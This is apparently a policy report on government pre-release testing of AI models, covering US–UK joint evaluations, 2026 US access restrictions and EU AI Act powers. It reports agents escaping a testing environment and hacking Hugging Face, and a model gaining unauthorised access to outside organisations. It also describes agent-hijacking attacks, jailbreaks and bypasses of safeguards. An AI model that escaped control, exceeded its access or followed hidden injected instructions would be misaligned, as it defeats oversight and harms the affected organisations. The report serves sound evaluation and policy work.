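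Independent tests of the same ability are useful because the two teams are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. The US cyber tasks came from past public competitions, so other researchers could repeat the test, but a model might have been trained on the solutions. Most of the British tasks were private, which lowered this risk but left outsiders unable to check the results. The British team found that Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. With so few tasks, the gap could reflect training on public solutions or a difference in difficulty.

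Neither the British nor the US cyber results suggested a large change in hacking ability between the June version of Sonnet and the upgraded one. The upgraded model solved one more apprentice-level task in the British tests and one fewer task on the US benchmark.

The US and British teams got different results for o1. The US team found that it solved every task any other model had solved, plus three that none of them had. The British team found that it did no better than the upgraded Sonnet and solved no vulnerability task that other models had all failed. The mix of tasks probably explains the difference, because o1's three extra successes were all in cryptography. A government might have concluded from the US results alone that o1 was better at hacking in general, or missed the improvement in cryptography if it had only the British results.

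The institutes came closest to replicating each other's work in the safeguard tests. According to the Sonnet report, one of the four US attacks was the jailbreak that the British team had developed for the June model. Both institutes applied it to requests from the same three HarmBench categories. The British graders checked whether the model complied, but not whether its answer was accurate, while the US grader judged how useful the answer was. The US test covered a weakness in the British measure, because a compliant answer can be useless to an attacker. The attack succeeded by both measures.

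The teams could also have run each other's cyber tasks with their own agents. Any difference in scores would then have come from the agent or how the team ran it, not from the choice of tasks.

### How one cyber score became a finding

According to the published summary, the upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5 per cent of the US cyber challenges, and the best reference model solved 35 per cent. The challenges came from Cybench, a public collection of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. The organisers had recorded how long the first human team took to solve each task, and the times ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

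In each attempt, the testing software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with some reasoning and a proposed command. The software ran the command in an isolated environment, added the output to the record and prompted the model for the next step. The attempt succeeded if the model submitted the flag, and failed if it had not done so within 100 messages. The team ran ten attempts at each task, for a total of 400 per model.

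Sonnet solved eight tasks in all ten attempts and five others in some of them: nine, seven, four, four and two times. It never solved the remaining 27. The institute summarised these results in two ways:

- **Pass@1** is the average success rate of a single attempt. Sonnet succeeded in 106 of 400 attempts, or 26.5 per cent.
- **Pass@10** is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. Sonnet solved 13 of 40, or 32.5 per cent. This was the figure in the summary.

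Pass@10 suits cases where an attacker can try repeatedly and easily tell when an attempt has worked. It gives a task the model solved twice the same weight as one it solved every time. The result also depends on luck when success is rare. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of solving it at least once in ten, so about one time in three the test would record the task as unsolved.

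The standard error depends on how much the scores vary from task to task. Sonnet's 40 success rates, most of them either 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.42. Dividing this by the square root of 40 gives 0.066, so the institute reported 26.5 per cent with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. The same calculation for Pass@10 gives a standard error of about 7.5 points.

The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 tasks (32.5 per cent). Two reference models, the June Sonnet and o1-preview, each solved the same 13 and one more (35 per cent), but succeeded on the extra task in only one of ten attempts. On Pass@1 the upgraded Sonnet was slightly ahead of both. The institute therefore reported that any difference between the models was smaller than the measurement error.

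The standard error does not cover differences in how testers build the agent. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave new scores for the upgraded Sonnet on the same 40 tasks a month later, in the o1 report. Its Pass@1 had risen from 26.5 to 29.8 per cent and its Pass@10 from 32.5 to 35 per cent. The later test used the released version of the model and revised agents, and chance may also have contributed to the rise. The change was about as large as some of the differences between models.

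The institutes stated several limits on their results. They tested only a few abilities and explicitly declined to judge whether Sonnet was safe to release. The model could also do better in real use than its score suggests, since users would have more time to find better methods and might spend far more money on each task. The agents suited the two Sonnet models better than the OpenAI ones, so the test was a poor way to rank companies. It was more useful for the question the institutes cared about most, whether the new model was clearly more dangerous than those already on sale. If Sonnet had no large lead even with agents that suited it better, a large lead in hacking was unlikely.

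Comparisons with people require similar caution. Competition times show roughly how hard a task is, but they come from teams of different sizes working under contest conditions. Cybench also consists of separate puzzles, so solving them did not show that Sonnet could move through a company's network undetected.

### Joint work since 2024

The institutes' news lists up to the summer of 2026 include no later joint report on an unreleased model. The British institute has published its most prominent tests since the joint tests under its name alone. When it tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

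The two institutes kept working together, and they first returned to the upgraded Sonnet, which was by then on sale. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, is about attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email, file or website so that an agent reading it may follow them instead of its user's. The new Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the June version did. US and British testers then developed attacks for the new model and tried them on tasks they had not used for development. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11 per cent of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. A test before release that relied on known attacks would have made the model look far more secure than it was.

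NIST also described the US centre's 2025 work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards as a partnership with the British institute. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both teams had access to its systems at various stages of development. Joint testing before release therefore continued into 2025, although the institutes published no joint scores for a named model from this work.

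The US and British institutes later worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and several developers to analyse data from a public competition. Gray Swan ran the competition, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

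The next single model the institutes evaluated jointly was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of the hosting arrangements.

On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones, the simulated company network that the British institute also used for Mythos Preview. The strongest US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In another test, Kimi K3 was given 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and it never succeeded in running code of its own choosing. The strongest US models did so for 20 flaws on average.

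The Kimi K3 assessment presents a single set of scores under both institutes' names, whereas the 2024 reports separated US results from British ones. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed the US centre as a partner in its work on frontier models.

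## The US restrictions of 2026 on foreign and British access

In 2026 the US government twice interrupted UK AISI's voluntary arrangements with US companies. In June the Commerce Department issued a legally binding order for Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using two new models, which cut off users around the world. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them. The request had no known legal force, but it put British testing before release in doubt.

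### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI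 Models* (2026), the licence requirement covered any export of the two models and any foreign person's access to them. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) reported that it was the first export control to target specific AI models.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included.

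Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later attributed the order to Amazon researchers getting past the model's safeguards and prompting it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit. This suggests that the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. The US government did not publish the order, so outsiders cannot compare its reasoning with Anthropic's.

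Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 on 26 June to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, all of them American. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

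### Whether the order affected British testers

The order came too late to prevent the British pre-release tests. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had tested both models before their launch, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic also named the institute among the organisations that had attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release.

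From 12 June, however, the wording of the order covered UK AISI too. Giving the institute access would have been an export to Britain, and the published accounts mention no exemption for government testers. The minister told the Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also includes foreign safety institutes among those whose access the US government restricted. Britain and the European Union lobbied for exemptions, but reports at the time suggested the Trump administration would refuse Britain (Chandler, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*, 2026).

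UK AISI therefore almost certainly lost access for at least two and a half weeks. It had regained access to Mythos 5 by 25 July, when it began the cyber runs in which agents acted against real people. eWeek noted that the model was otherwise still restricted to selected US organisations, so the institute seems to have received an exception.

During the Lords debate, one peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including weaknesses that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister did not dispute this, but replied that the institute had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on the risks. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Both accounts can be true if the British testers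 found narrower weaknesses.

Whatever the British found did not stop the launch. The US government sent a letter and had both models switched off within hours.

At a meeting in Seoul in July, delegates from national safety institutes asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar restrictions, according to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

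### Informal control over releases

Before it lifted the June order, the US government was already influencing releases without issuing orders. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. One was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later made the request about British testers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. OpenAI began with a limited release.

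By August the government was also deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's trusted-partner programmes, according to CNBC's sources. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House still called participation voluntary.

US testers were meanwhile getting more access. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of testing before general release. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to give designated US government partners more early access to its most capable models, and to provide technical staff and computing power for their tests.

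### The withholding of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given UK AISI access before the release, although comparable US organisations had received it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. That claim leaves aside the Claude 3 models of March 2024.

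Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, went on general sale the same day. British testers could use it like any other customer, but its safeguards block some of the cyber and biology work that Mythos 5.1 allows. Testing it would therefore show what the public could access but reveal less about what the underlying model could do.

Anthropic did not explain the decision. In its release announcement, the company said it was working with US officials to give more US and foreign partners access as soon as it could. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

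The British government did not criticise Anthropic publicly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Privately, officials feared that US companies were becoming more protectionist, in line with the Trump administration. The GPT-6 Astra test was the best evidence at that point against a general ban, since a US company had given British testers access to a major new model that same month.

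### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to either outlet, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that "they're American companies", and the official said the policy was for the US to review every new frontier model first. The second was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

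The security argument has some merit for models that are good at hacking. Such a model can find flaws in software that the US government uses, and officials would want time to fix them before anyone else could look for them. But a short confidential test by an ally is much less risky than a public launch. The models may also be less well protected in the US than supporters of the argument assume. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian in October that the leading companies could not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models.

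If US testers go first, British testers can still test a model before release as long as the US tests finish early enough. Suppose a company has a model ready 30 days before launch. If the US tests take 20 days, UK AISI has ten left, enough for a light test. If they take all 30, UK AISI can start only after release. A US-first rule could explain why UK AISI was able to test GPT-6 Astra before release but not Mythos 5.1, though neither government has confirmed this.

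It is also unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. These models were already public when Politico published its report. If the request covered them, UK AISI would have lost the chance to get weaknesses fixed before launch, and perhaps access to versions with fewer safeguards.

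Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, citing Mythos 5.1 as evidence. The model came out more than three weeks before the report, and Anthropic has not confirmed that it acted because of the White House. The link is plausible because the official described an existing policy. Whether OpenAI withheld anything is unknown.

### The reversal and the November models

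On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph also reported that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to Butcher's summary in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

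The reports do not say whether US testers still go first, how long British testers get or whether the White House attached any conditions. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Both the request and its reversal became public through the press, without published terms that Britain could later cite.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. This is probably an underestimate, because 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal, and the request may have been in force before Politico learned of it.

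British testers received at least one of the models released in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, about a week before its launch. It is less clear whether Anthropic gave the institute Mythos 5.2 before release. The OpenAI test shows that access had resumed in practice, but not that it had returned to normal at every company.

The September episode shows that a developer's home government can stop an ally's access with an informal request, without a licence rule or a published decision. Anthropic had never promised Britain access to each new model, so its apparent compliance broke no promise. The June order probably made the request more persuasive, because Anthropic had lost two products in one evening and had good reason to avoid another dispute with the administration.

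### Whether testing should rest on law

In July 2025, well before these events, a Member of Parliament asked whether the government would give UK AISI statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

Parliament also has trouble finding out how well the voluntary system works. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's answer that the government does not give a running commentary on tests. With that policy in place, the public learned from a newspaper that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1.

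The June order added to the pressure for a law. In the Lords debate four days later, the peer who described the institute's findings asked the government to let the institute delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in Britain. The minister again pointed to existing regulators.

Narayan has been more open to legislation. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July, he defended voluntary testing, noting that UK AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He also said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, which weakened his main evidence for the voluntary system.

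According to the Telegraph's preview of his speech on 12 October, Narayan would warn that frontier companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He planned a narrower measure, amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the duty of companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. The amendments would help the government learn of attacks but would not require any developer to share a model with UK AISI.

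Commentators outside government disagreed about the Mythos 5.1 case. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change attributed the problem to the US government, which he said increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He argued that foreign institutes that rely on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, and called any British strategy that depends on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". If McBride is right, a British law demanding early access could increase US resistance.

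Some members of the Lords wanted Britain to build its own model instead. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, said a team there could train one for millions of pounds, not billions. A British model would be useful if the United States cut off supply again, but testing it would reveal little about the dangers of the US models that people in Britain use.

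### What a British law could compel

Only legislation could give UK AISI the power to demand a model. Parliament could, for example, bar companies from releasing a frontier model in Britain until the institute has tested it, and fine those that refuse. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the testing requirement covers only the underlying model or also agents with tools and network access. How well the law worked would depend on what the US government had told the company.

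If the White House had made a request rather than given an order, a British law could make a difference. A company that wanted to cooperate could reply that British law left it no choice. A more reluctant company would have to weigh the administration's displeasure against a fine or the loss of British customers. It might still give in to the White House, which has a say in who can use the company's most sensitive models. It could also obey both governments by launching later in Britain than elsewhere.

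A formal order like the one in June would be much harder to overcome. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access, so giving British testers the models without one would have broken US law. A British court could fine the company for refusing, but it could not easily make a company in California commit an offence there. Britain's strongest penalty would be to keep the model off the British market, which the June order had already done. Britain would have somewhat more leverage over London-based Google DeepMind, but DeepMind's US parent would still have to obey US export law.

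Even without an order, a duty that applied to models released in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to US organisations. Parliament could close this gap by requiring tests of the underlying model, with safeguards removed, whenever any version is on sale in Britain. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have sold Fable 5.1 in Britain only if it gave Britain access to the model underlying both products. Anthropic might have accepted this, or it might have withdrawn Fable 5.1 from Britain, in which case British customers would have lost access to it.

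The European Union has legal powers to evaluate models, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get faster access. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and did not have access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA does not hold the evaluation powers, so its experience is only weak evidence about what those powers can achieve.

A British law can change what a company is willing to do, but Britain would need an agreement with the US government to remove a US prohibition. A paper publicised by the University of Surrey after the June order recommends negotiating access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement could exempt UK AISI's testers from future export orders and reserve a fixed number of days for their testing after the US review. A later administration could still break the agreement, but breaking a written commitment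 to an ally is harder than privately asking two companies to wait.

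## Allied joint exercises and the European Union's legal power to evaluate models

Most US allies have much less access to unreleased American models than Britain does. Several work with Britain and the United States on common testing methods through a network of national institutes. The European Union belongs to this network too, but it also has a law that lets it demand access to a company's model.

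### The network and its members

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

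The network grew out of a statement that ten countries and the EU agreed to at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The United States then hosted the first meeting in San Francisco. Germany and Italy had backed the statement but did not get seats of their own, while Kenya got a seat without having backed it. The network's descriptions of itself list its members but give no criteria for joining.

China did not sign the Seoul statement, and the network has not explained why China is absent. The reason is probably that the United States invited governments it already cooperated with on technology and security. China's lack of a national institute in 2024 can't be the whole reason, because Australia joined about a year before it announced its own.

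### The joint exercises

The network has run three joint testing exercises, none of them a pre-release test. In the first exercise, in November 2024, US, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released four months earlier. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts missing from a text it had been given. Small differences in method, and in how each team hosted the model, changed the results. For example, a team that compresses the weights to save memory might get different answers from a team that runs them in full.

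Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, and every member except the United States took part. The testers wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and some were jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm.

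The main methodological problems were in translation and grading. A literal translation can make a realistic request seem odd. For example, a prompt about cheque fraud means little in a country where nobody writes cheques. The testers also used another language model to grade the answers, and its grades did not always match those of human reviewers. If the grader is weaker in Telugu than in English, a difference in scores may come from the grader rather than the model being tested.

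The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The same nine members took part, using both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They were more interested in how to run such tests than in which model did best. Testers of agents have more settings to agree on than testers of chatbots, such as which tools the agent has, how many steps it may take and how often it may retry. They also have to read the record of a run to tell whether a failure came from the model or from a broken tool.

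Public models suit joint exercises. To share an unreleased model, a developer would have to trust up to ten governments, and the model could leak from any of them. With open weights, every institute can run the same model. The exercises therefore help members compare their results, but they don't give any member earlier access to models.

The network's members have since turned some of what they learned into guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of key practices and open questions for automated tests. In July 2026 the network met again in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and continued that work with companies and civil society groups.

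Network members with fewer resources may still have trouble using the guidance. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the American policy research group IAPS, suggests joint funding to set up a secretariat and help these members.

### What Britain shares with Australia

On 25 May 2026 the British and Australian governments signed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* promises shared research findings and information on what frontier models can do, joint work on testing methods and possible staff exchanges. It does not mention shared access to models, which Britain's announcement of its 2024 memorandum with the United States had also included.

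Britain may not be free to share its access to models with allies, because its agreements with developers can restrict what UK AISI passes on. If the institute found before a launch that a model could break into a certain kind of industrial control system, it could tell its Australian colleagues that models in general are improving quickly at such attacks. It might need the developer's consent to name the model or describe the attack.

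Britain can still freely share some useful tools and knowledge. UK AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, so an Australian tester can run the same kind of test on a model as soon as it goes on sale. Exchange staff can also learn skills that are hard to write down, such as how to tell when an agent has cheated. This would help Australia understand a new model sooner after its release, but it would still depend on Britain or the United States for any warning beforehand.

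Britain has made similar arrangements with other allies. It announced a research partnership with France in February 2024 and a joint statement on AI safety and security with Germany in June 2026.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as The Next Web noted. They would therefore cover a Chinese company that sold a closed model in Europe.

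Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, as amended up to July 2026, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company is complying with the Act. It may also investigate the most capable models for systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the whole EU. In either case, it must first consult a board of member state representatives.

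A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt an investigation of systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission, which can appoint them to carry out evaluations. Most are European, but the panel also includes experts from the United States, Britain, Canada and China. All serve in a personal capacity and have signed a confidentiality declaration.

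*Article 92* mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can ask for the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can also ask for all the access the company's own employees have. The company must also remove any technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

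This access is deeper than any that OpenAI or Anthropic has described giving British testers. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that sensitive test questions are kept from the company.

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 allows it to request that the company reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, or that refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

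The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

### Whether the powers apply before release

The Act does not require companies to submit models to the Commission for testing before launch. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission could demand to evaluate models before their release in the EU, but Article 92 does not state this, and other parts of the Act make that reading less likely.

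Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, quotes the most important exemption for unreleased models in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed. A company could therefore argue that the AI Office cannot yet evaluate an unreleased model.

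The companies' own duties begin before a model goes on the market. According to the European Commission, they must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that they must also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The EU's code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed, commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Commission has no clear power to insist on testing an unreleased model itself, but it can later ask what tests the company did and fine the company if they fell short.

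The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, so a dangerous model is not enough by itself. For example, it could try to use this power if a company announced a launch for the following week and its documents showed that it had skipped the required risk assessment. The Commission would probably have to act on those documents without having tested the model.

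The Commission's power to evaluate a model may be disputed when the model's release is restricted. Anthropic could say that it never placed Mythos 5.1 on the EU market because only US organisations received it. But if Anthropic sold Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, in the EU, the Commission could argue that it was entitled to examine the underlying model with the safeguards off.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

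Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are the first serious test of these rules. OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how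 companies monitor the use of their models.

The Commission has since asked more specific questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

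Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has a case, because both incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

Pistillo's analysis, written before the incidents, gives the Commission further arguments. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly because the Act treats research aimed at a product separately, exempting it only until the company puts the model into service. He argues that using a model inside the company can count as putting it into service. On his reading, the Act could apply to a model before any customer saw it if OpenAI's staff already used it for their daily work.

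This argument is weaker for US companies, because the relevant definition refers to a company's own use "in the Union", and a model that runs in California for staff in California doesn't obviously fit. Pistillo also considers a rule that covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU. This rule may explain the Commission's interest in whether the attacks hit European organisations, although an organisation hacked by an agent isn't using the agent's output in the usual sense.

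If the agents ran on models already on sale in the EU, the companies can't rely so easily on an exemption for work done before release. The exemption is most convincing as a reason to refuse inspection of an unreleased model, and less convincing as a reason for a company that sells models in Europe not to tell the Commission how it assesses the risk that its models will escape from tests.

### What each approach gets from a foreign company

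| | British voluntary access | EU legal power |
|---|---|---|
| When testing can start | Before release, if the company agrees | After release in the EU; earlier access is legally doubtful |
| How deep it can go | Whatever the company offers, which has included helpful-only versions | Up to everything employees have, including weights and source code |
| If the company refuses | No penalty | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
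| If the test finds a serious danger | Advice to the company and warnings to defenders | A demand to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, backed by fines |
| Record by early December 2026 | Tests of unreleased models since 2024 | Formal requests for information |

The voluntary approach has so far produced much more testing. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, before its launch. The Commission was still assessing written answers about five months after the summer's incidents, and it would have to consult the board and set a deadline for access before it could start an evaluation. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November, so at this pace the Commission might not finish evaluating a model until after the company had replaced it.

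The EU's legal power is more useful against a company that doesn't want to cooperate than against a US prohibition, which EU law can't remove any more than British law could. Anthropic could leave UK AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 without penalty, whereas a company that refused a valid EU request would risk a large fine. The EU is also a big market to give up.

The two approaches can also work together. The AI Office says it prefers to check compliance through technical discussions with companies, and a company may be more open if it knows that a formal demand could follow. The case of OpenAI and Anthropic partly supports this, because the AI Office found their voluntary documents inadequate and had the power to require more, which a British official would not have had.

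The Commission will need enough people who can test a frontier model to use its deeper access well. Pour Demain, a European think tank, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups also urged the EU to build capacity to check companies' evaluation results, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

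## US and British tests of Chinese open-weight models

US and British testers can examine most leading Chinese models without a law or an agreement, because the developers publish the weights. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. UK AISI tested some of the same models. The two institutes roughly agree on how far these models trail American ones in hacking. Critics dismissed CAISI's report on DeepSeek as trade policy presented as security research.

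### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the US models, only gpt-oss has open weights.

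CAISI used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance in fields such as cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics. The other six presumably covered security and political content.

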